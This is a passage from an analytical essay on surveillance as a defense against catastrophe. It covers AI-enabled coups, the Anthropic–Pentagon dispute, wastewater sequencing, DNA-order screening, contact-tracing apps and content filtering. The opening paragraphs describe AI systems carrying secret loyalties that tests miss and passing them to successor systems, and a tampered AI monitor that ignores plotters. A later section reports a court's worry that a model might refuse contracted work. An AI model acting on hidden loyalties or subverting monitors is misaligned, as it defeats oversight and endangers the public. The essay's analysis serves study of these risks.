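*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also warns that someone could take over an automated military through political subversion, a cyberattack, or hidden instructions planted by insiders. It refers readers to research by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, whose 2025 report for the research organization Forethought, *AI-Enabled Coups*, names three main dangers. Leaders could openly build AI systems that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Someone could give the systems a secret loyalty that tests don't detect. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

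80,000 Hours suggests that AI systems with a secret loyalty could pass it on to the successors they help build, until secretly loyal systems were running parts of the government and the army. It adds that a coup may not take a large force. A few battalions have sometimes been enough because they persuaded the rest of the army not to intervene.

A central monitoring system would be an especially attractive target. In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, software decides which scenes the human officers see. Someone who altered the software could make it ignore the plotters and flag their opponents, and honest officers would have no obvious way to tell. A plotter in 1991 would have had to win over the officers. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025), says public bodies almost never switch on technical safeguards by default in their AI systems, which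 suggests few of them are preparing for such tampering.

There are reasons to doubt that any of it will happen. Coups almost never occur in mature democracies, and armies have good reason to be careful with autonomous weapons. Most powerful people today would lose out if one small group took everything, so they would try to stop it. A plotter might also hesitate to rely on AI systems that could turn on him. Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders, and it might refuse more consistently than frightened soldiers do, although whoever trains the AI decides what it refuses.

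### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, spent much of 2026 arguing with the AI company Anthropic over that decision. The Department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions, but wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, two uses it said its contracts with the Department had never included. In February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", DW reported. Anthropic later stressed that its exceptions covered broad areas of use and gave it no say over particular operations.

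On 27 February the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, that label had historically been applied to foreign adversaries, and it required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. Anthropic filed two lawsuits.

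In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she noted Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology only days before the designation, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. She also found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to the models in national security systems.

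In the other case, which concerned a different rule, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Department by two votes to one on 25 September. According to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the Department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed, though it did not doubt the company's good intentions. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of defense work, including work by contractors, but doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration urged the judges on 18 November to refuse. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels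 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they would probably agree to rehear the case.

The dispute was about who may rule out using Claude to watch Americans. It is not evidence that the Department did so or planned to. Some human analysts could refuse to do such work, but if a model does it, the refusal may have to come from the model's maker, and the government can treat that refusal as a security risk. The majority's fear also resembles the worry about secret loyalties, since in both cases a supplier could make a military model behave in ways its user doesn't want.

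Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, doesn't want companies to have this role. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, he objects to using closed-door contract talks to settle how much surveillance people face, and says Congress should pass privacy laws. He has a point, because a company can change its policy or lose the contract to a less scrupulous competitor, and voters can't remove its management.

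### Comparing the risk of attack with the risk of capture

Whether a central defense is worth its danger depends partly on two probabilities that nobody knows. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the chance of catastrophe without the system is 0.2 percent a year. The system cuts this to 0.05 percent but adds a yearly chance that someone captures it and does equal harm.

| | Yearly risk of catastrophe | Yearly risk of capture | Chance of either within 50 years |
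|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 0.2% | None | 9.5% |
| System that is hard to capture | 0.05% | 0.1% | 7.2% |
| System that is easier to capture | 0.05% | 0.2% | 11.8% |

The system makes people safer if the risk of capture is 0.1 percent a year, but less safe than they would be with no protection if the risk is 0.2 percent. The break-even point is about 0.15 percent, or one capture in roughly 670 years. No political scientist can distinguish a yearly risk of 0.1 percent from one of 0.2 percent for an institution that has never existed, so the model can't be used to decide whether to build the system. It does show that cutting the risk of attack by three quarters is not enough by itself to justify building it.

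The model assumes that the yearly risks stay constant, that attacks and captures are independent, that capture is impossible without a system, and that the two disasters are equally bad and both final. Changing these assumptions can reverse the result.

If capture does only half as much harm as a catastrophe, perhaps because people often overthrow the regime, the system that is easier to capture becomes worth having. Its expected harm over the 50 years is then equivalent to about a 7.1 percent chance of catastrophe, less than the 9.5 percent chance without it. But if capture is more than about one and a half times as bad as a catastrophe, because it lasts for centuries, even the system that is hard to capture does more harm than good.

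The timing of the capture risk also matters. Suppose it starts at zero, while the founders are still in charge, and rises steadily to 0.4 percent a year by year 50. The 50-year total is again about 11.8 percent. But the chance of disaster over the first ten years is only about 0.9 percent, compared with 2 percent without the system, so the system would look like a success. From about the nineteenth year, it adds more risk each year than it removes. By then people would have had nearly two decades to get used to it, and its controllers would have strong reasons to keep it running.

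### Reasons to accept the risk

Some people think capture would be much less bad than a catastrophe. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* expects a few generous rulers to keep everyone comfortable. It argues that less generous rulers could not easily push them aside, because each generous ruler might control weapons terrible enough to deter an attack, much as North Korea deters the United States. 80,000 Hours mentions a related argument that dictators torture dissidents partly because they fear losing power, so a ruler who could never lose it would have less reason to torture them. It doesn't find this argument compelling.

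North Korea is a poor model for a tolerable future. As a commenter on the post replied, its nuclear weapons protect the regime, but its citizens have nothing similar to protect them from the regime. He added that people at the bottom will not stay comfortable for long without the power to insist on it. A secure ruler might still persecute people out of spite or fanaticism, and people who seize power are more likely than most to have such motives. Most people might live tolerably under concentrated power, but they would depend on the character of rulers they did not choose and could not replace.

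A better argument for accepting the risk is that extinction cannot be reversed. Most tyrannies have ended, and people who survive one can rebuild, so even a small reduction in the risk of extinction might justify a larger risk of oppression. This argument holds for threats that could kill everyone. But Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15 percent of the world's population, and humanity would probably recover from that. If the choice is between a recoverable catastrophe and a world regime people may never be able to remove, irreversibility counts against the central defense.

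The illustration leaves out that an unprotected world could also lose its freedom if a disaster led to the kind of hasty crackdown that Bostrom hopes to prevent by building a system in calm times. Suppose that without the system there were also a 0.05 percent yearly chance of a smaller disaster that led to an equally harmful emergency regime, and that the system would prevent all such disasters. The 50-year risk without the system would then be 11.8 percent, the same as with the system that is easier to capture.

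Emergency powers prepared in advance have a mixed record. Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president suspend civil liberties to protect public order. On 28 February 1933, the day after the Reichstag burned, Hitler's government got President Hindenburg to use this power in a decree that stayed in force until 1945.

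## Biosecurity by surveillance

Governments use "biosurveillance" to mean both testing sewage and having police check that a traveler is still in her hotel room. These activities have very different effects on who has power over whom. Such systems are easiest to compare by what they monitor, which can be pathogens in wastewater, orders for synthetic DNA, contacts between people, or what individuals do, listed roughly from least to most revealing about ordinary people's lives.

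Whether Buterin objects to biosecurity surveillance depends largely on the kind. In his story about 2042 in *d/acc*, wastewater monitoring and open-source analysis of social media had caught the two previous potential pandemics early enough to stop them.

### Pathogens in wastewater

Scientists found poliovirus in sewage as early as 1939, and many countries now test wastewater for Covid and influenza. Most of these tests look for a fixed list of pathogens, so they would miss an engineered virus that isn't on the list. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can in principle detect a virus nobody has seen before.

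A treatment plant collects small amounts of sewage over 24 hours. A laboratory extracts the genetic material and sequences it as short fragments called reads, sometimes a billion or more per sample. Most reads come from bacteria. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on early detection of pandemics, reports in its summary *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* that human viruses account for only about 1 read in 10,000.

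A new pathogen can stand out in several ways. A read may resemble a known human virus without quite matching it, or it may join a piece of a virus to laboratory material such as a plasmid, a ring of DNA that researchers use to carry genes. An unfamiliar sequence may also become more common every week, as it would in an epidemic. Analysts then need the rest of the genome to judge what they have found. SecureBio (2025) tested a program that rebuilds the genome outward from a suspicious read, and reported that the program did extremely well on a construct combining the Covid virus with a plasmid.

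AI helps sort the genetic sequences. In January 2025 researchers released METAGENE-1, a model built like a chatbot's language model but trained on more than 1.5 trillion letters of genetic code from wastewater. Such a model can learn what ordinary sewage contains and flag unusual sequences, even if no database has anything similar. But software can't find a virus whose fragments were never sequenced, and sequencing enough fragments is expensive.

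In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (2025), Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated how much this sequencing would cost. They combined sequencing data from earlier wastewater studies with estimates of how many local people were infected at the time, then calculated how many reads a laboratory would need each week to collect 100 reads of a given virus. The table gives the estimated yearly cost at a single site. The ranges are wide because the earlier studies found very different amounts of virus for the same number of infections.

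| | Detection by the time 1% of people have been infected | Detection by the time 0.01% have |
|---|---|---|
| Virus like norovirus, reading everything | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.91 million |
| Virus like Covid, reading everything | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $1.98 million to over $1 billion |
| Virus like Covid, after enrichment | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

In a city of a million people, a system that can detect an outbreak when 0.01 percent of people are infected would detect it at 100 infections, compared with 10,000 for a system that needs 1 percent. If infections double every four days, the more sensitive system detects the outbreak almost four weeks earlier.

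Enrichment makes that affordable. The laboratory adds molecular probes that pull out genetic material from about 40 known respiratory viruses before sequencing. But this works only for viruses somebody has already thought of, and Grimm and colleagues warn that it may make the system worse at finding unexpected ones. The row without enrichment is probably the relevant one for the attack Bostrom worries about, and no health department could afford the upper end of its range.

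According to CIDRAP's *Detection of a single measles infection using untargeted ultra-deep metagenomic sequencing*, researchers found measles virus in a sample taken on 14 September 2025 from a plant near Chicago that serves more than a million people. The county knew of one infected person in the area, an unvaccinated child who had fallen ill two days before. Detecting one child's infection among so many people is remarkable, but the researchers finished the analysis on 3 October, 19 days after taking the sample, and the county had already confirmed the infection in September. One success is also little evidence of how often the method misses single cases.

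The sample came from CASPER, a network that was sequencing sewage weekly at 30 sites in ten states. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* (2025) says that much of the network's data is public. By March 2026 the network had shared 1.3 trillion reads, and anyone with enough computing power can search them for an outbreak, even if the government would rather they didn't. Nationally, no single body runs the sequencing. Adalja, Cicero and colleagues complain in *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (2026) that American programs have grown up largely independently, with different methods and standards and no national strategy. This makes results harder to compare between cities, but it also means nobody can quietly switch off the whole system.

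### When a pooled sample stops being anonymous

A wastewater sample from a million people protects each person's privacy because it mixes their waste together. The protection weakens as sampling moves upstream and fewer people contribute to each sample. In January 2022 scientists in Wisconsin found a strange variant of the Covid virus in a city's wastewater. They sampled one branch of the sewer after another until they had narrowed the source from more than 100,000 people to fewer than 30, who shared six toilets in a commercial building. They concluded that a single person had probably been shedding the virus for about a year. They offered the employees tests, and the 19 who took one all tested negative. The scientists kept the city and the company secret, but a less scrupulous investigator could have published the address.

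PHA4GE's *Ethics and legality of wastewater pathogen surveillance*, guidance from an international alliance of public health scientists, rates the privacy risk as minimal for populations above 50,000, low from 3,000 to 50,000, moderate below 3,000, and high for a single institution such as a dormitory. These are sensible rules of thumb, but monitoring can harm a group even if no individual is identified. For example, a prison governor who finds drugs in the sewage from one wing can punish everyone in it. The University of Auckland's *What we could know about what you do in the loo* (2025) notes that some American prisons have hired companies to test their sewage for Covid, and that one company monitored opioid use in Detroit neighborhoods of fewer than 7,000 people. The Microbiologist describes work by researchers who looked for ethical rules for sewage monitoring in prisons and found none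 designed for it.

Police already use sewage data. In Australia, according to the history magazine Distillations, they use it to see whether crackdowns on drug trafficking have reduced consumption, and in the Chinese city of Zhongshan they have used it to help find a drug manufacturer. The Australian use seems harmless because it measures the effect of a policy and doesn't target a person, whereas the police in Zhongshan used residents' sewage in a criminal investigation.

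Sequencing adds another risk, because stool also contains human DNA. *Reconstruction of the personal information from human genome reads in gut metagenome* describes an experiment on stool samples from 343 people in Japan. With the donors' genetic data for comparison, the researchers could match samples to people with 93.3 percent sensitivity. But each sample came from one person, and identifying someone from a city's sewage would be far harder. Laboratories can also delete the human reads, as was done for *Statewide multi-year wastewater sequencing reveals dual origins of HIV-1 signal*, which hides the cities' names as well to avoid stigma.

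PHA4GE reassures health officials that privacy laws in most places don't treat pooled sewage data as personal information. This makes monitoring easier to set up, but those laws therefore do little to stop a city from passing the data to the police. PHA4GE's template for data-sharing agreements limits use to public health, which is a good rule, but it binds only those who sign the agreement.

Monitoring wastewater at large treatment plants favors the many, because it does well on most of the four questions that test for this. It protects nearly everyone, including people who have never heard of it, although it draws no samples from the roughly one-fifth of American households that use septic tanks. Utilities, health departments and universities share control, and outsiders can inspect much of the data. People connected to a sewer can't refuse to be sampled, but whoever controls a sample from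 a million people can do very little to any one of them with it. Sampling a single building doesn't favor the many unless the people in it have agreed and the results go only to health workers.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

A biologist who needs a gene can type its sequence into a website and receive the DNA by mail. Screening is meant to catch orders for genes from pathogens such as smallpox. The supplier compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks the customer's identity and whether they have a legitimate reason to want it. If something looks wrong, an expert usually reviews the order. A laboratory with permission to work on a dangerous virus can still buy parts of it.

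Screening DNA orders is a much narrower kind of surveillance than monitoring everyone. It affects a small number of customers, mostly at universities and companies, at the point where a digital design becomes a physical object. But suppliers have had little obligation to screen. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, do so voluntarily, and they make an estimated 80 percent of the world's synthetic DNA (Baum, Berlips et al., 2024, *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*).

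Screening by suppliers with 80 percent of the market gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose that screening catches 95 percent of dangerous orders wherever a supplier uses it. If buyers chose suppliers at random, in proportion to market share, screening would stop 76 percent of dangerous orders. But a determined attacker would look for a supplier that doesn't screen, and would need to find only one. Screening is a weakest-link defense, like the dikes on Hirshleifer's island. Suppliers that screen also pay for checks that their competitors avoid. Laboratories can buy their own synthesis machines too, so a rule that covers only mail-order suppliers would not be enough.

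Customers also have a reason to dislike screening, because a sequence may be a valuable trade secret and sending it to an outside database could reveal it. The database's list of blocked sequences needs protection too, since publishing it would help terrorists identify dangerous ones. SecureDNA, a free system designed by biologists and cryptographers, is meant to keep both the customers' sequences and the list secret.

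In simplified form, SecureDNA works like this.

1. The supplier's software cuts the order into short pieces and converts each piece into a number, *m*.
2. It picks a random number *b* and sends *m*^*b* to a group of key servers. To them this looks like noise.
3. The servers jointly apply a secret key *k* and return *m*^(*bk*).
4. The software removes *b*, which leaves *m*^*k*, and sends that to the database.
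5. The database holds the same kind of code, *h*^*k*, for every hazardous piece *h*. If two codes match, the order contains something dangerous.

Neither the key servers nor the database can read the DNA. A one-way code without a key would be too weak, because the pieces are so short that somebody could encode all the likely ones and compare the results. No server holds the whole key. In the design's example, any three of the five servers can do the calculation together, so the system keeps working if two go offline. To get the key, an intruder would have to break into three servers before the key shares are next changed.

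Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on 67 million base pairs (the letters of DNA) from real orders in the United States, Europe and China. It would have refused 0.41 percent of the genes. Each refused gene was closely related to the hazard it matched, so by their count there were no random false alarms. They expect fewer than 100 refusals a day worldwide on the first pass. The prototype cost about $8,000 a year to run, which is too little to excuse a supplier from screening.

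*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025), an independent review, reports no break in the cryptography but found that the servers could not properly confirm who was querying them. Under some conditions, this weakened the limits that protect the secret list. SecureDNA adopted the review's correction in a later version. The review also notes that the SecureDNA Foundation creates the key, issues the root certificates that show who may take part, and releases the software. Everyone therefore still has to trust one foundation, even though several servers divide the daily operation.

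Screening also has to keep up with AI, because software can now redesign a protein so that its sequence changes a lot while its function may stay the same. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) worked with four synthesis companies to test screening software against such redesigns in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a study in *Science*. They used AI to design more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, entirely on computers, and found that the screening software missed many of them. They then helped write a patch that greatly improved detection, though WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that a small fraction still got through.

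This is a fairly good example of the benefits of central coordination. A few experts found a flaw and could fix it for many suppliers at once, before any known attack. But the fix protects people only if the suppliers install it. SecureDNA addresses this problem by having its database return a signed and dated record of which version it used to check an order. Inspectors could ask to see the record.

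At the end of 2026, no general law in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom appears to require every supplier to screen each order and customer. Older laws do restrict some complete viral genomes and some exports.

- **United States.** The White House published a framework in 2024 that would have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 the Trump administration ordered officials to revise or replace it. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January, which would make screening compulsory. PolicyRisk (2026), a site that summarizes bills, lists audits and fines of up to $750,000 among its provisions. In July the bill had still not moved past its introduction. A rival bill, which the House Science Committee presents as biosecurity "without regulation",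 would support voluntary standards.
- **European Union.** The Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would put screening duties on suppliers throughout the union. Parliament and the member states have to agree on it before it binds anyone.
- **United Kingdom.** The government published screening guidance in October 2024. Suppliers may ignore it without penalty.

Screening protects everyone and inconveniences few people, so it does very well on the first question, but the others are harder. Whoever writes the list could use it to block a rival's research or a foreign competitor's medicine, and outsiders can't fully check the list because parts of it are secret. SecureDNA keeps customers' orders private but doesn't protect customers from an unfair refusal. If screening became compulsory, as it must to close the gap, refused customers couldn't go elsewhere. Even so, the list-writer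 would gain power only over a particular product and would learn almost nothing about anyone's private life. Compulsory screening favors the many if refused customers can appeal to somebody other than the list-writer. Without such an appeal, it doesn't favor the many, but the danger still makes it worth having.

### Contacts between people

Long before phones existed, health workers traced contacts by interviewing infected people. This is slow, and people can't name a stranger who sat behind them on the bus. In 2020 many countries tried to fix these problems with phones, which can detect each other over Bluetooth. The countries disagreed about where to match infected people's phones with the phones that had been near them.

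Singapore launched an app called TraceTogether in March 2020. The health ministry gave each phone a supply of temporary codes that only the ministry could link to a phone number. Phones that came close to each other exchanged codes and stored them. If a user tested positive, she uploaded her stored codes, and the ministry decoded them into a list of people to call.

A group of mostly European researchers led by Carmela Troncoso of EPFL, a Swiss university, published a different design that April, called DP-3T (Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing). Each phone makes its own secret key and replaces it every day by passing it through a one-way function, so that *K*ₜ = *H*(*K*ₜ₋₁). It uses the day's key to generate random-looking codes and broadcasts them one at a time, switching every few minutes. Other phones store the codes they receive. A user who tests positive can upload her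 key from the first day she was infectious. Nobody can run the function backward, so her codes from before that day stay secret. Every other phone downloads the key, computes the codes her phone has broadcast since that day, and warns its owner if it received any of them for long enough to matter.

| | TraceTogether | DP-3T |
|---|---|---|
| Where the matching happens | At the health ministry | On each phone |
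| What the server learns from an infected user | Whom she met | Her own random keys |
| Who warns her contacts | A health worker | Their phones |
| What police could get from the server | A list of her contacts | Keys that don't say whom she met |

DP-3T is not perfectly private. If you met only one person all week and your phone warns you, you know who was infected. Someone with a Bluetooth receiver and a camera at a doorway could also record codes and faces, and later recognize the people who uploaded their keys. But that person would have to monitor each doorway separately and would learn only about infected people, whereas one order to Singapore's ministry could produce a list.

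Singapore's ministers had promised to use the data only for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a home affairs minister, told Parliament that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations under the ordinary criminal procedure code. The government then said the police had already done so in a murder case. By then more than three quarters of residents were using the app or a wearable token that did the same job. In February Parliament limited police access to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping.

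The new limits do not seem to restore the original promise. A general power to demand evidence covered the data from the day the app collected it, so no official had to break into anything or change a law to give the police access. In this respect TraceTogether was typical of function creep.

Encryption does not necessarily keep contact-tracing data from the police. The German app Luca, which recorded visits to restaurants, encrypted its data so that the venue and the health office had to cooperate to read it. After a man died in a fall outside a restaurant in Mainz in November 2021, the local health office pretended there had been an infection, the restaurant released the data, and the police contacted 21 possible witnesses. Prosecutors later admitted they had lacked a sufficient legal basis. The DP-3T protocol would have prevented this because it creates no list of visitors.

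### What the health authorities lost

One worry about DP-3T is that protecting privacy might lead to more deaths. The best evidence on this comes from England and Wales. The National Health Service (NHS) first tried a centralized app, but in tests it detected only about 4 percent of nearby iPhones, because Apple restricts what apps can do over Bluetooth in the background. In September 2020 the NHS launched a new app built on Apple and Google's system, which closely resembles DP-3T.

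Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated the app's effect in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (*Nature*, 2021). About 16.5 million people, or 28 percent of the population, used it regularly. If people mixed at random, both parties to a meeting would have had the app only about 8 percent of the time. Between late September and the end of December 2020, it sent about 1.7 million warnings. About 6 percent of the people it warned, or roughly 100,000, later reported symptoms and tested positive, a share similar to that for manual contact tracing.

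Wymant and colleagues used figures like these, and assumptions about how carefully people isolated, to calculate that the app prevented about 284,000 cases (range 108,000 to 450,000). A second method, which compared neighboring areas where different shares of people used the app, gave 594,000 (range 317,000 to 914,000). The corresponding estimates of deaths prevented were about 4,200 and 8,700. The lower figures seem safer to rely on, since people who install a health app may also be more careful in other ways, and comparing neighboring areas can't fully remove that difference.

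Either way, the app prevented many infections without giving the government a list of anyone's contacts. The main thing officials gave up was the ability to deal with people individually. When the app warned someone, officials couldn't call her to explain the risk or ask if she needed food, and they couldn't tell whether she stayed at home. From late September, people in England had a legal duty to isolate if a human tracer told them to, but not if the app did. Until December, people warned only by the app also couldn't claim the £500 support payment for poorer people in isolation, because the government had no way to confirm that they had received a warning.

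Officials also could not see who had infected whom, which can reveal that one choir practice or one nightclub started a whole cluster. But users' phones still sent back anonymous statistics, which Wymant and colleagues needed to make their estimates. In a later study, also in *Nature*, Luca Ferretti and colleagues used the app's anonymous data on seven million contacts and found that the chance of infection at first rose by about 1.1 percentage points for each hour people spent together. Epidemiologists had wanted a number like that since the start of the pandemic.

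Nobody has run both designs in the same population, so we can't say how many extra infections, if any, the decentralized one allowed. Singapore said that TraceTogether and its other digital tools cut the average time for tracing contacts from four days to under a day and a half. But Australia's COVIDSafe, which used the same centralized approach and cost about A$21 million, found only two infected people in more than two years whom manual tracers had missed.

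DP-3T takes information away from the center, but someone still has to write the rules for the phones. Apple and Google, both based in California, decided which apps could use their decentralized system. In April 2021 they blocked an update to the NHS app because it would have asked infected users to share the list of places they had visited. The update might well have been useful, but a British voter who wanted it had no way to overrule either company.

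DP-3T nevertheless favors the many. It protects its users and the people around them, researchers can read the published design, and anyone can delete the app. Its controllers could do little harm with the data on the server, although Apple and Google could in theory change the software on the phones. TraceTogether also protected people, probably quite well, but it fails the test. Its controller held a list that could be used against the people on it, and refusing the app became difficult once shops and workplaces required it for entry. A government could justify it only by arguing that the disease was dangerous enough to outweigh that power, and since the NHS app succeeded, it would also have to explain why DP-3T wouldn't be enough.

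### What individuals do

Some governments went further and watched people's behavior directly. Poland told people in quarantine to install an app that prompted them at unpredictable times to send a selfie within 20 minutes. Software then checked their face and location. After an outbreak in Seoul's nightclubs in May 2020, South Korean officials used phone-mast records to find more than 10,000 people who had been nearby. They also used card payments and security cameras. The outbreak ended with a few hundred known cases. But some of the clubs were popular with gay men, who feared that a call from a health official would reveal their sexuality to their families or employers. The city had to offer anonymous tests to persuade people to come forward.

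Unlike the others, these systems can reach people who refuse to cooperate. That matters if a few careless people can restart an epidemic. It is also why Bostrom's panopticon watches everybody. But Poland and South Korea were looking for infected people who mostly had no wish to hurt anyone, so their experience provides almost no evidence about whether such a system would catch a biologist secretly making a virus.

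China's health codes covered far more people. An app showed a green, yellow or red code based on a person's tests, travel and contacts, and people with a red code could not board trains or enter public buildings. In June 2022, depositors who had lost access to their savings at several rural banks in Henan province set out for its capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. Their codes turned red, although they had no connection to an outbreak. An official investigation found that local officials had turned 1,317 depositors' codes red. The authorities punished five officials.

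Somebody misused the system by changing an entry in a database, without new cameras or skilled hackers, and more than a thousand people could not travel. A system that decides where each person may go fails the last of the four questions about as badly as a defense can. It does no better on the third, because people could not see how it assigned their color or refuse to carry it.

For a virus much deadlier than Covid, brief, legally supervised monitoring of people known to be infected could still be worth the danger. The case for monitoring the whole population between epidemics is much weaker, because the system would prevent few infections then but would give officials the same power over protesters.

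## Content filtering on platforms

Technology companies search enormous numbers of private files, mostly without suspecting anyone in particular. Microsoft alone checked 9.6 billion items for child sexual abuse material in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). Some filters compare files with a list of known illegal material. Others are classifiers, AI models that judge new material. AI companies also filter their own services to block or report users who ask for help with something like a biological weapon.

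| | List of known files | Classifier for new material | Misuse filter on an AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | Lawmakers define the crime, and child-protection organizations compile the list | The company, within the law, by choosing training examples and a threshold | The AI company |
| Who sees the content | Software, then often a reviewer if a file matches | Software, then moderators for much of what it flags | Software, and sometimes staff if it flags a conversation |
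| Who can appeal | The account holder, to the company or a court | The account holder, to the company or a court | The user, to the company, if it offers an appeal |

### Known pictures and new ones

List-based filters use short digital fingerprints called hashes. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel of a picture changes, so companies use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes the picture. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain have legal permission to keep abuse images. They hash these images and give companies the list of hashes. A company's software then hashes each upload and looks for a close match, so the company never has to store the illegal pictures.

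Outsiders can hardly check such a list of hashes. Nobody can turn a hash back into a picture, and in many countries possessing the originals is a crime. A user can't tell whether a given hash stands for an abuse image or a political cartoon, and the company can't easily tell until a file matches and somebody looks at it.

A classifier can find new pictures of abuse that no list contains yet, but it has to guess from appearances. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's classifier flagged the photos, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but the investigator had trouble telling him so because he had lost his Google phone number and email along with the account. Google still refused to restore the account, according to the New York Times, which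 reported the case in 2022.

### Ten million false alarms

Suppose a detector checks 10 billion messages, of which one in a million is illegal. It catches 90 percent of the illegal messages and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the legal ones.

| | Number of messages |
|---|---|
| Checked | 10,000,000,000 |
| Illegal | 10,000 |
| Illegal and flagged (correct flags) | 9,000 |
| Illegal but missed | 1,000 |
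| Legal but flagged (false flags) | About 10,000,000 |

Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct, because legal messages outnumber illegal ones by a million to one. If this were one day's traffic and a reviewer needed 30 seconds per flag, the company would need more than 10,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. They would spend nearly all their time looking at innocent people's private messages.

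A rate of one abuse item per million is realistic. Microsoft identified over 26,000 among its 9.6 billion items, or 2.7 per million, and its filters presumably missed some.

Published error rates look much better than those in the example, but most measure something different. Google reported that human reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items its hash matching flagged in 2024, or 0.54 percent. This is the share of flags that were wrong, whereas the 0.1 percent in the example is the share of legal messages that the detector flags. To match Google's rate, the detector in the example could wrongly flag only about 50 of the 10 billion messages, or one in 200 million.

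Hash matching may be that accurate, since it looks only for near-copies. The European Commission cites an estimate of at most one false match in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used hashing tool. The estimate comes from testimony to the US Congress by Hany Farid, who helped develop PhotoDNA. In December 2026 more than 600 scientists disputed such figures in an open letter. According to TechRadar's *Chat Control*, they cited studies in which perceptual hashing was less precise than claimed and easy to evade.

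Classifiers are much closer to the example. The Commission reports that Thorn, a nonprofit that makes detection software, can set its classifier to 99 percent precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so both figures can be true only for a particular mix of legal and illegal pictures. If the classifier catches 90 percent of illegal pictures, about one in ten of the pictures it checks must be illegal. Illegal material is far rarer among ordinary messages, where a 0.1 percent false positive rate produces the ten million false flags in the table.

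Other companies count errors in ways that probably miss many of them. Meta's error rate of 0.12 percent for 2024 means it restored about 1,800 of 1.5 million items after users appealed. A wrong flag counts as correct if the user didn't appeal. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, found that its moderators took no action in 13 percent of the cases its software had flagged. That is a good rate for software that looks for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. But grooming is probably far more common per message on Yubo than in ordinary email, so the same software would do worse on email.

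Companies can reduce false alarms by requiring two detectors to agree. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, false alarms would fall from 10 million to 10,000 and correct flags from 9,000 to 8,100. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because detectors trained on similar pictures tend to make the same mistakes.

### Checking messages before encryption

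End-to-end encryption lets only the sender's and the recipient's devices read a message, so a filter on the company's server can't check its contents. Client-side scanning avoids this problem by checking the message on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption.

One argument for content filtering is that without it, the police learn about fewer images of child abuse. Reports to NCMEC about the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 1,015,000 in 2022 to 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes part of the fall in its reports to encryption, though part may also come from a change in counting, because NCMEC now lets companies bundle reports about the same viral incident. Every copy of an abuse image that circulates harms the child in it again, and a report sometimes leads the police to a child who is still being abused. Encryption protects the two people who exchange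 such an image, but the child is usually neither of them and can't protect herself by choosing a safer app.

It is hard to say how many children the reports save. The Commission concludes that voluntary scanning appears to make a significant contribution, and mentions thousands of identified children. But Germany's figure of about 19,000 a year includes cases unconnected to the internet. The Commission also could not establish a clear link between reports and convictions.

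Apple announced the first concrete design for client-side scanning in August 2021. An iPhone would compare photos with a hash list as it uploaded them to iCloud, Apple's storage service. The list would contain only hashes that child-protection organizations in at least two countries had supplied. Cryptography would hide the matches from Apple until an account had about 30 of them. An Apple employee would then look at the matching pictures and, if they showed abuse, report the user to NCMEC. People who didn't store their photos in iCloud would avoid the scan.

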